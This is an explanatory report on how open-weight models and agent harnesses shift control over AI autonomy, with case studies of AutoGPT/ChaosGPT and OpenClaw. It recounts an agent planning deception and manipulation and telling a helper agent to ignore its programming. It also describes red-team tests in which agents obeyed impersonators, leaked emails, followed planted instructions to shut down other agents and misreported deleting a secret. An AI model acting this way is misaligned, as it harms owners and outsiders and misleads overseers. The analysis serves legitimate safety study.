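# Open-weight models and the absence of any single grantor of AI autonomy

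## Open weights, agent software and the power to grant autonomy

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output, for example by running commands, sending email, browsing the web or buying things. A company that holds the only copy of a model can set the terms for running it and for connecting it to such software. Once a developer releases the model for download, anyone with the hardware can run it with whatever tools and freedom they like, so no single party decides whether it may act on its own.

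Open models and open agent software are separate things, but people often confuse them. AutoGPT, an agent program from 2023, and its notorious offshoot ChaosGPT were open software that sent requests to OpenAI's closed models, yet people regularly cite them as early examples of open-weight AI.

### What a developer publishes

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, billions of them in a large model. They determine how the model processes its input, and so what text it produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) identifies the weights as the component that matters most for governance. They are the result of a very expensive training process, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further for their own purpose. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models are not fully open source,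 because developers usually don't release the training data and code. Without these, outsiders can't rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run it and change it. A closed model is one that others can use only through a service that its developer or a licensed host controls.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then more widely through a hosted service, and finally as full weights, after which it could not take the model back.

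Model weights do nothing by themselves. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a user also needs a place to download the files, a format that other programs can load, and an inference runtime, the program that performs the model's calculations. With these, the model can take in text and produce text, but an agent requires more.

### How text becomes action

To act as an agent, an open-weight model also needs a harness, the software that gives it goals, runs its tool calls and keeps it going from step to step. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the resulting system as a loop of planning, acting and observing. By their definition, a system without this loop isn't an agent.

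In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) breaks down the agent loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. In Bolin's example, someone asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the software.

1. The harness builds a prompt. It contains the request, but also general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders and network connections are allowed and when to ask for permission, and the name of the current folder.
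2. The model produces text in reply. In this case the text includes a tool call, a structured request to run the command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command on the user's computer.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole thing, now longer, back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats, in principle hundreds of times, until the model returns an ordinary message with no tool call in it. The harness shows that message to the user and waits.

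The model emits text, and the harness turns some of that text into commands, so the model never touches the file itself. Between steps 2 and 3, the harness can pause for human approval or continue without it. Step 5 doesn't technically require a human either, because the harness can supply the next goal itself and restart the cycle.

In Codex, much of the agent's autonomy is set in a text file on the machine of the operator, meaning whoever sets the agent running and chooses its tools and goals. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, part of the Codex documentation, describes the options. The approval policy can be as strict as "untrusted" or as loose as "never", and an automatic reviewer can replace the person who would otherwise approve the agent's actions. A separate setting controls the sandbox, which limits the files and connections the agent can reach, and its loosest value is "danger-full-access".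 According to Bolin, even a tight sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so any tools the operator adds from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

The same file selects the model. It can point to OpenAI, to another company's service such as Mistral, Azure or Amazon Bedrock, or to a model on the operator's own computer. Changing a few lines switches the model's supplier and leaves the approval policy unchanged.

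Even when the model is closed, the operator decides whether Codex stops to ask for permission. OpenAI's control over an individual operator comes mostly from its ability to stop supplying the model.

### Three places to run the model

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a range of model access, from internal company use to full public release. For agents, three arrangements cover most of the important cases.

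When an operator reaches a closed model through its developer, the developer is also the provider, the party that runs the model as a service. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke an account or discontinue the model. It can potentially see a lot, because each request carries the conversation so far, including whatever the tools have returned (step 4 above), though some customers opt into terms under which OpenAI doesn't keep their data. It can also change the model for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which outside evaluators found to be excessively flattering and to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have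 done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its own open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Providers have only partial control over agents that use their models. Cutting off an account prevents the agent's next step, but any program the agent has already started keeps running. Providers also can't fully control who gets access through accounts. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) collected 513 open-source projects that use 64 existing services to provide independent access to models, with techniques such as managing credentials and rotating work across accounts.

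An operator can also rent an open-weight model from a host. Amazon Bedrock and Hugging Face run models from many developers on their own machines, and OpenRouter puts many services behind a single interface. The host then has the provider's powers to refuse a customer, look at the traffic and cut the customer off. The developer is no longer involved, unless it is also the host. But a host can only deny access to its own machines, so the operator can still use the same weights through a competitor or download them.

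When an open-weight model runs on the operator's own machine, none of the developer's controls work on that copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that someone else can put the model into an autonomous agent with tools without the developer knowing. The developer keeps only its rights under the licence. The model licence in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lets the licensor terminate after a material breach, and the user must then stop using the model. It's hard to see how that works when the licensor can't observe the breach. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, even though Meta's licence expressly prohibited such use.

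Users can switch off safeguards that the developer ships alongside the weights, and they can remove the ones inside the model by fine-tuning. Casper (2025), in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of models on Hugging Face tuned specifically to lack safeguards at about 7,000.

Two practical obstacles remain. Most people get their weights from a few sites, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that removing a model from those sites is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though it doesn't affect existing copies. The other obstacle is hardware, as Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models still need substantial computing power and expertise to run. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models at home, found members who valued working offline, privacy and freedom from silent updates, but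 also steep learning curves and inadequate machines. If an operator has to rent machines to run a large model, the provider can at least shut them off.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse the operator | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its developer | The developer | The developer and the operator | The developer, for all users at once; the operator |
| Open-weight model from a host | That host, though not its competitors | The host and the operator | The host, on its own machines; the operator |
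| Open-weight model on the operator's own machine | Nobody | The operator | The operator |

The table leaves out the owners of the systems an agent acts on. A bank can freeze an account, a mail service can lock a login and a website can block an address. Each sees only a small part of what the agent is doing, but their power to refuse doesn't depend on where the model runs.

### Autonomy, authority and access

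Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a human approving each step. Authority is permission to act on a resource, from someone entitled to give it. Access is the ability to act on the resource, with or without permission. The three often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

Suppose an office worker gives an agent access to her mailbox, tells it to find an unpaid invoice, and leaves the approval prompts on. The agent proposes to open a colleague's mailbox too, which a misconfigured mail server allows, and she clicks yes without reading the prompt. The agent now has access to the colleague's mail, but it has no authority, because the mailbox wasn't hers to offer, and no autonomy, because she approved the step.

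Now suppose the colleague says the agent may look, but the server is working properly and rejects the login. With the prompts still on, the agent has only authority. Suppose instead that the colleague has never agreed, the server is working properly, and the owner has turned the prompts off. The agent works through the owner's mail all afternoon without asking anyone. It has plenty of autonomy, but neither authority over the colleague's mailbox nor access to it.

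A grant is the consent that lets an agent run autonomously or use a resource, and a grantor is the party that gives it. The owner is a grantor for her own mailbox. A seizure occurs when an agent gains access that no one entitled to grant it has granted. In the first version, the agent commits a minor seizure when it reads the colleague's mail. The term doesn't imply malice or cleverness. It also applies if the owner orders the agent to read the colleague's mail, because she isn't entitled to grant that access.

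Ferreira (2026) gave a stricter definition of autonomy in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, published that September. Under this definition, an agent is autonomous when no principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for, retains authority over it. The test is whether anyone holds a revocable mandate, which is a record of what the agent may do for them. If someone does, the agent is "delegated", however much it does unaided. A self-driving car is therefore delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

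Everyday usage goes by behaviour, so a car that drives itself is autonomous and an agent with its approval prompts off is more autonomous than one with them on. Neither fact matters under Ferreira's definition. An agent can be autonomous even if someone else set its goals, owns it and can shut it down, as long as nobody has kept authority over what it does. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* is a theory paper with no empirical results, and the everyday sense is easier to apply to an incident because investigators can check a log to see whether a human approved a step. But the stricter definition makes clear, as the everyday one does not, that a principal can create an autonomous agent simply by giving it goals and keeping no authority over it.

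### Given or taken

People who think about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how it would gain power. Some think an AI system is dangerous only if people give it power, which would make withholding power the obvious remedy. Others think a sufficiently capable system could take power that nobody gave it.

Open weights seem to make it harder to limit AI autonomy by withholding it. The developer of a closed model can refuse to supply it to a reckless operator. Once the weights are published, the developer can't do this, and even if a thousand operators keep their approval prompts on, another can turn them off. Some conclude that the distinction between given and taken power no longer matters, but others disagree.

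So far, there is little evidence that openness makes loss of control more likely. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release, and they say they will add it if that changes. Z.AI has a stake in that judgment, since it publishes open-weight models. The argument from open weights also has a gap, because a published model can no longer be withheld, but publishing it doesn't give anyone the password to a colleague's mailbox. Actual incidents can partly show how much protection that leaves, and the same four questions apply to each.

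1. **Who let the model act?** Usually an operator who switched it on, but a provider that kept supplying the model belongs in the answer too.
2. **What was that party entitled to give?** An operator can hand over their own mailbox, money and computer. They can't hand over anyone else's.
3. **Who could have withdrawn it?** A right to withdraw is worth little to someone who couldn't see what was happening or had no means of stopping it.
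4. **What did the agent take beyond the grant?** This is where seizure comes in. A break-in that the operator ordered counts as much as one that nobody asked for, so the answer has to include what the agent's instructions were.

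## AutoGPT and ChaosGPT in 2023

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, normally answered one prompt and then waited for the next. Within weeks, people outside the company had written free software that kept it working towards a goal without further prompting, and one of the first goals users gave it was to destroy humanity.

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, describes the origin of its main rival. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondered if he could automate the whole company. His program worked better as a task manager, and a friend named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence. The first version couldn't carry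 out the tasks it listed, but other developers soon published versions that could.

Nakajima isn't a software developer by trade. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2023 newsletter essay *On AutoGPT*, Nakajima had GPT-4 write the code. By then, building an agent harness took very little skill and required only a paid account from OpenAI.

### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT ran the same kind of loop as Codex. The user first entered a name, a role and up to five goals. At each step, the model wrote out its "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, and then chose a command. The commands let it search the web, read and write files, run code, or start another GPT agent.

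Mowshowitz describes the work as a queue of tasks. GPT-4 generated tasks, put them in order, carried them out, and added more based on the results. It could break a large task into smaller ones until one was small enough to do directly.

A job like this soon exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, so AutoGPT stored text in chunks outside the model and loaded the relevant ones back into the prompt when needed. By default the chunks sat in a file on the user's computer, but the user could choose a database service such as Pinecone instead. This memory didn't work especially well. Users complained that the agent lost focus, left tasks unfinished and got caught in loops.

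In its ordinary mode the program stopped after each step. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the project's README as it stood in April 2023, lists the user's options at that approval prompt:

- type "y" to authorise the next command;
- type "y" with a number to authorise that many commands in a row;
- type "n" to quit;
- type some feedback for the model.

The second option gave up a good deal of control, since the user was approving commands the model hadn't proposed yet. Continuous mode removed the approval prompts. The user switched it on by adding "--continuous" to the command that launched the program, and stopped the agent by pressing Ctrl+C. The developers advised against using it, warning that it was "potentially dangerous" and might cause the AI to run forever or do things the user would not usually authorise. AutoGPT's later user guide repeats the warning word for word.

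The developers also disclaimed responsibility. Anyone who used the software agreed to assume all the risks and to cover the developers' costs if someone made a claim against them. So Richards supplied the switch, but each operator decided whether to use it. Leaving the switch out would probably have achieved little, because anyone could have edited the code to add it.

OpenAI charged for every call to the model, so a runaway loop was expensive. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per thousand tokens of input (about 750 words) and 6 cents per thousand of output, and AutoGPT called it again at every step. AutoGPT's developers told users to set spending limits on their OpenAI accounts. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist Kahn interviewed, thought accidental bills were the most immediate risk of the new agents, although he could also imagine the agents becoming difficult to control.

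### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT's release, a YouTube channel called ChaosGPT posted a video of about 25 minutes. Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, an entry that the site's editors had yet to confirm, gives its title as "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". An anonymous programmer had modified AutoGPT and cast it as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Early versions of AutoGPT came with the aim of running businesses to increase net worth. The programmer supplied five other goals:

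1. destroy humanity;
2. establish global dominance;
3. cause chaos and destruction;
4. control humanity through manipulation;
5. attain immortality.

The programmer chose continuous mode. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, the program displayed a warning to continue at their own risk, and they typed "y" at the final yes-or-no prompt.

Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent first proposed finding the most destructive weapons available to humans. The agent searched Google and found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in destructive weapons.

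ChaosGPT later started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT produced a plan to deceive it and instructed it to ignore its programming, but the agent still refused to cooperate. ChaosGPT then went back to searching Google by itself.

When Vice first reported on the project, its only effect had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence". The audience then grew quickly, mostly because people found the stunt funny or alarming. According to Know Your Meme, the video had over 119,000 views within a week.

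A second video followed within days, and Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reported that the account had around 2,600 followers by then. The agent reviewed its resources and decided to start with the more achievable goals, which meant manipulation. It planned to use Twitter to win people over while concealing its intentions. It then tweeted that the masses are easily swayed, with the hashtags #Domination and #Control, and promised one of its followers a reward "under our rule".

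All of this comes from the operator's videos and tweets. In the *ChaosGPT* thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user asked how anyone could know that the agent was still running. The operator may have left out dull parts or helped the agent along, and the press coverage doesn't show whether either happened. The reports agree that the agent achieved little.

None of them describes a seizure either. The programmer was entitled to run software on their own computer, pay for their own OpenAI calls and post from an account set up for the project, and the agent stayed within those rights. It came closest to taking something when it tried to talk the helper out of refusing. But the helper was another GPT agent started by the operator's own harness, so persuading it would not have given ChaosGPT access to anyone else's property. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt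 to destroy humanity with AI*, the agent's plan for manipulating people specified staying within the law.

### An open harness on a closed model

Sources disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder reports that it ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, which lets programs send requests to the company's models. Futurism describes the underlying project, AutoGPT, as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous, which is accurate but doesn't establish which model ChaosGPT's operator ran. A user in the forum thread thought it used mostly GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 for the helpers.

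The forum user's version fits AutoGPT's design best. By default, the program used GPT-4 for the main work and GPT-3.5 for lesser jobs such as summarising files. That would also explain why both names appeared in the coverage, since the helper in the video ran on GPT-3.5. But the question remains open, because AutoGPT also had a setting that used GPT-3.5 for everything, for people without access to GPT-4, and this operator had modified the program.

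It makes no difference for control, because both models were closed and only the harness was open. People at the time often missed this. Vice called the video a look at "the current state of open-source AI". In *auto gpt open sourced disaster*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked sarcastically who could have guessed that people would do this with open-source AI models.

AutoGPT could also send its requests to Microsoft's Azure service, a licensed host of the same models. ChaosGPT apparently used only one provider, as the video's description reportedly named the official OpenAI API. OpenAI could have cancelled the programmer's key, which would have stopped the agent at its next step. The programmer was anonymous to the public but must have had a paid OpenAI account.

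Another commenter in the LessWrong thread noted that one company, OpenAI, held a "stop button" for any agent that relied on its API. If the agent did something frightening, OpenAI could end the episode by banning it. An agent on an open model would have no such button and might go on starting copies of itself unnoticed. The commenter hoped that the first AI disaster would be one that people could stop and learn from.

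OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT by cancelling its API key, but Vice, The Decoder and Futurism report no action by the company, even though the technology press covered the story widely and ChaosGPT's Twitter account followed only OpenAI's official account. OpenAI may have cancelled the key without these outlets reporting it. In the forum thread, one user demanded an immediate shutdown, and other users answered that there wasn't much to worry about.

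Twitter may have banned ChaosGPT's account. A user in the same thread mentions the ban and considers it unfair, on the grounds that the bot published its secret reasoning and the whole thing was obviously a joke. This is weak evidence, since it is a passing remark from someone with no stated connection to Twitter. If it's true, the only party known to have withdrawn anything from ChaosGPT had no control over the model or the harness.

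OpenAI also influenced the agent through training. The helper, which ran on GPT-3.5, refused to research weapons, presumably because of how OpenAI had trained the model. It kept refusing when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming, but this didn't stop the main agent, which continued with the same goals and still used OpenAI's technology. With an open-weight model, the operator could have removed the refusal by fine-tuning.

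### The open models of 2023

An operator who wanted to avoid OpenAI could have connected a harness to one of the open models of the time. Nathan Benaich, an investor, told Kahn in an April 2023 interview that most of the new agents relied on costly calls to OpenAI, but that they might one day run on free models as capable as GPT-4.

In August 2023, *AgentBench* (Liu et al., 2023) tested more than two dozen models on eight kinds of interactive task, such as working in a computer's operating system, querying a database and shopping on a website. As in AutoGPT, a model had to choose an action, read the result and choose again. GPT-4's combined score was roughly four times that of the best open model tested, and none of the open models had more than 70 billion parameters. The weaker models had trouble reasoning over many steps and following instructions. An agent needs both skills constantly,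 since one bad command can send the rest of a run in the wrong direction.

In 2023 anyone could give an open-weight model full autonomy, but the resulting agent wasn't very useful. People who wanted a capable agent paid OpenAI for access to its models.

These scores are out of date because open-weight models have since improved greatly. Harnesses such as Codex can now use models from more than one supplier, and AutoGPT later added support for other models, including Meta's Llama, according to the third-party notes *AutoGPT*. Someone could now repeat the ChaosGPT experiment without relying on any provider.

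### What observers concluded

Mowshowitz took the episode as evidence that people would not refrain from turning models into agents. One hope for AI safety had been to build models that only answer questions, however clever they became. Such a model has no goals of its own, so in principle people could ask it how to build a fusion plant without worrying about what it would do next. The plan fails if anyone can turn the model into an agent by wrapping some code around it. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not doing that," he wrote, and it had gone badly. He also thought ChaosGPT partly answered the question of why an AI would want to destroy humanity, because it showed that someone would tell it to.

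Mowshowitz concluded that it was good for people to build agents early. If everyone had waited ten years while the models kept improving, and someone had then written a harness, the first agents anyone had to deal with would have been extremely capable. He called this danger an "agent overhang". If people turn each model into an agent as soon as it appears, agents improve gradually, and their early failures serve as warnings while the damage is still small.

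Mowshowitz's argument depends on agents being inevitable. That was less clear in April 2023 than he allowed, because the best model was closed. OpenAI could have tried to ban unattended loops from its service. The ban would have been hard to enforce, since operators could disguise their requests, but OpenAI didn't have to sell them access. Once a strong model's weights are published, its developer can no longer refuse access, so Mowshowitz's premise has become more convincing with time.

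It also depends on people heeding the warnings, and Mowshowitz himself was pessimistic about that. He predicted that safety testers would find behaviour in later models that everyone had previously called unacceptable, and that the companies would add some safeguards, loosen their standards and release the models anyway. If he was right, early failures are much less useful than his argument requires. Some LessWrong readers also worried that agents were arriving before anyone had done enough research on their safety. Early agents also give developers practice in building better harnesses, which stronger models can then use.

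Mowshowitz also discusses an objection from the writer Sarah Constantin, who argued that programs like AutoGPT weren't agents in the sense that matters. She thought a dangerous agent would need a causal model of the world and goals that stayed stable as its understanding changed, and she didn't expect AI to have these in the 2020s. If she was right, watching AutoGPT fail would teach people little about the systems they should fear. Mowshowitz replied that people across the internet would tinker for years and probably supply whatever was missing, and that the commercial rewards would be enormous. He also expected growing economic pressure to give agents more authority. By 2026, owners of the agent software OpenClaw were giving it access to their own accounts.

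The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, accepted in *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to use dangerous weapons. But it argued that if someone one day builds an AI that can cause severe harm, only one person needs to ask it to. The newsletter called this an example of the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each take a step alone, the most willing of them decides for everyone.

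ChaosGPT is good evidence that someone will ask an AI agent to cause severe harm, since such a person appeared less than a week after AutoGPT's release. It is weaker evidence that one person is enough, because this operator needed OpenAI to keep answering requests, hundreds of them if the run was long, and OpenAI could have stopped at any point. The newsletter's claim fits an open-weight model on the operator's own machine much better, because the operator can start that agent alone. Even then, the agent may not succeed in causing severe harm if it still has to get past other people's defences.

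Many observers were not worried. Vice concluded in its second article that "we do not currently have much to fear" and that the bot was a reminder that what language models can actually do is write. A user on OpenAI's forum compared the bot to a troll rather than a hacker, pointing out that most critical systems have passwords and that the AI was no better than an ordinary hacker at getting past them.

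On this reading, the episode showed that a weak model can do little with autonomy, however much it is given. ChaosGPT's operator wanted it to cause as much harm as it could. It had web access, could run code and didn't have to wait for approval, yet it ended up searching Google and posting threats.

This is the best account of what happened in April 2023, and Mowshowitz agreed with much of it. He thought AutoGPT was harmless for the time being and had accomplished next to nothing. But the result depends on the model, which was the part that improved fastest afterwards. The forum user's point about passwords doesn't depend on the model in the same way, and ChaosGPT never tested it. None of the reports describes ChaosGPT trying to log in to anyone else's account or break into a server, so we don't know how a stronger model with the same instructions would have done.

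## OpenClaw in 2026: owners who hand over their own accounts

OpenClaw is a free agent program that people install on their own computers and direct through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Like AutoGPT before it, it is only a harness and needs a model from elsewhere. AutoGPT mostly searched the web and wrote files, whereas OpenClaw works inside its owner's email, calendar and messages.

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as what Binns (2026) calls a "weekend project". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, traced its name from Warelay (the first version relayed WhatsApp messages) through Clawdbot and Moltbot to OpenClaw. Steinberger made the last two changes in the final week of January 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to "Clawdbot" on trademark grounds.

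Interest in the project grew rapidly at about the same time. Willison noted that it had over 114,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, when it was two months old, and by early March it had 247,000. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of how OpenClaw agents behave, reports that Moltbook, a social network for the agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. There may be fewer owners than agents, since one person can run several.

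In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that an independent foundation would take over OpenClaw. Neither he nor the foundation can decide who runs the software, because its licence lets anyone copy and change the code.

### What an owner hands over

Depending on the setup, an OpenClaw agent can read and send mail, manage a calendar, post in chat channels, browse the web, change files and run shell commands. Owners can also connect financial tools. TechRadar's *OpenClaw is creating a new privileged access problem for security teams*, an article by an employee of a security firm, notes that organisations used to secure these systems separately, but a single assistant may now have access to all of them.

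When OpenClaw runs on a personal computer, it can by default reach every file, stored credential and service on the machine. Owners who want to give it less access have to set that up themselves, for example by running the agent on a separate rented machine and connecting accounts one at a time. In version 2.0, released in August 2026, the sandbox is still off by default.

The agent's instructions are ordinary text files containing its personality, its operating rules and some facts about its owner. The harness passes these files to the model at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, so an owner who accepts the normal setup also lets the agent rewrite its own rules.

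OpenClaw doesn't have to wait for a message before it acts. It has two ways of starting unprompted:

- **Heartbeats.** Every 30 minutes, by default, the harness wakes the model and tells it to follow a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the model returns an all-clear, which the harness hides from the owner. Otherwise it can answer an email, run a script or message the owner.
- **Cron jobs.** These run at set times, for example to send a briefing at 7 every morning.

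Anthropic's personal agent, Claude Duet, gives its users less freedom than OpenClaw does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Duet AI agent to manage work in the background*, Duet needs approval before it sends messages, makes payments, signs documents or deletes files. It won't move money between accounts even if the user approves. Anthropic set those rules for everyone who uses Duet, while each OpenClaw owner sets their own.

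### Choosing a model and changing it

The owner picks a model, closed or open-weight, by naming it in OpenClaw's configuration. As with Codex, switching models leaves the rest of the setup unchanged, including the agent's accounts, files, memory and schedule. Owners can also let OpenRouter select a model for each request, as OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains. An agent might then use several models in one afternoon without its owner having chosen any of them.

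OpenRouter also publishes the best available figures on which models owners use. In early December 2026, OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* listed 504 models. The most used that month was Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, with about 3 trillion tokens. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came second and MiniMax M3.1 Flash third. The top ten included no Claude models and only one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, which was tenth with 125 billion tokens.

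Some of the leading models are open-weight. The investor Tunguz writes in *The Great Segmentation* that GLM-5.3-Flash, which ranked fifth, came out under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. But Chinese models aren't necessarily open, so the ranking doesn't give an exact share for open-weight models.

The figures also leave out owners who pay Anthropic or OpenAI directly and those who run a model at home. They count tokens rather than people, which favours cheap models that owners leave running all day.

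Running a model at home was probably uncommon. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, a first-person account of a year running agents, says that owners usually reached the model through an API or a subscription they already paid for. It describes local models as a difficult option because of the cost. So even owners who chose open-weight models mostly relied on a host that could have refused them.

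### When Anthropic stopped the flat rate

One provider did restrict OpenClaw. On 3 April 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic announced that Claude subscriptions would no longer cover outside agent tools from the next day. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* reports that a $20 subscription had let heavy users run agents that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API.

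In Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), Cherny said that Anthropic had limited capacity and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) put the increase at up to 50 times for thousands of users. Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers and shared workarounds.

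Anthropic had stopped covering OpenClaw use under its subscriptions, but owners could still use Claude if they paid by the token. In May it partly reversed this decision, announcing that subscribers could use OpenClaw again within a monthly credit. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) gives the planned credits as $20 for the cheapest subscription and up to $200 for the most expensive. Anthropic then paused the credit plan. A notice dated 15 June in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits.

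Nobody seems to have counted how many owners switched models, paid more or gave up after the April change, but anecdotes show that switching was possible. Axios reported that some owners were looking into local models. A blogger on Bubbles rebuilt his OpenClaw setup from scratch, replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with Z.AI's GLM-5, which then wrote most of his post about the switch. In a forum thread on Price Per Token, one user had settled on MiniMax and two ChatGPT subscriptions. Another had moved to GPT and found that it was "not the same". A third recommended Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that he ran for free through Nvidia.

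OpenRouter's rankings don't establish whether OpenClaw owners moved away from Claude after April. Two Chinese models, GLM 5 Turbo and MiniMax M2.7, topped its May list for OpenClaw, but Chinese models had overtaken American ones on the service well before April. China Innovation Watch reports that on 24 February they accounted for 61% of the tokens used by OpenRouter's top ten models. According to DIGITIMES, Chinese models processed about 9.9 trillion tokens in the last full week of March, and American ones about 3 trillion. Many owners had presumably chosen cheaper models by then.

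Companies offer a rough comparison. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* describes a surge in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended some models because of government restrictions. But price was a motive for companies too. Some of the Chinese models cost a twentieth as much as Claude Mythos, and the crypto exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI use because fees were rising.

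So the April episode is a poor test of whether one provider's refusal can stop an agent. It suggests that a refusal would mostly affect how good the agent is, because the harness keeps working and owners can switch to another supplier by changing the configuration. A better test would require a provider to cut off a model entirely and someone to track what the owners did afterwards.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

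In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents wide permissions and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with an email account and access to a Discord chat server. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and use their tools without restriction.

Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent's owner had set it up and could change or revoke its permissions. Other people could talk to it but had no authority over it.

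The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. They looked for examples of failure and didn't try to estimate how often failures happen. The study also can't show whether Kimi or Claude is safer, since the agents faced different tests.

Many of the failures came from agents obeying the wrong person. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files for people with no connection to their owner, as long as the request didn't look harmful. Ash gave an outsider the senders and subject lines of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine. Someone posing as Ash's owner got it to delete its own memory and instruction files and to reassign administrator access. Ash also followed rules that an outsider had put into a shared document, trying to get other agents to shut down and removing people from the Discord server.

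Sometimes the agents did damage while trying to help. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret, then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so with the researcher's approval it reset its entire email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the email still in the mailbox on the mail company's website, and he had to reinstall Ash's mail software. On another occasion, a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens.

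The agents also turned down some bad requests. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, although the researcher insisted that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis wouldn't edit stored emails directly, though it was technically able to. Doug warned Mira after noticing that a researcher was making the same odd file requests to both of them. Mira had already complied, but the two agents agreed to be stricter.

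In one test, Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, kept breaking off with an unknown error, which the researchers attributed to Moonshot's API. Kimi's weights are public, but Quinn used the model through Moonshot's own service, so Moonshot still had a provider's control over it. The owner could have moved Quinn to another host, though any bias in the weights would have remained.

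### Permission without initiative

The agents rarely used their heartbeats, cron jobs and almost unlimited permissions to work on their own projects all night. People started most of what the agents did, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owner had told them to act autonomously, as Ash's had.

Technical faults may explain part of this. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. The researchers installed a newer version of OpenClaw on 10 February, which fixed some of the problems. Even then, they didn't see an agent use its schedule to pursue a goal unless someone had explicitly told it to.

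An agent that has been granted autonomy still needs something to do. For an agent to set up an email account overnight, for example, the scheduler has to wake it, and its checklist has to contain the unfinished task. The model then has to choose a next step instead of asking for help or reporting that nothing needs attention. The step has to work, and the agent has to leave itself a note so that it continues at the next heartbeat. The agents could have written such notes into their own checklists, but almost never did.

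The agents usually got stuck during setup and needed a person to help. The researchers describe one exception, in which an agent worked for several hours and got an email service running by comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes.

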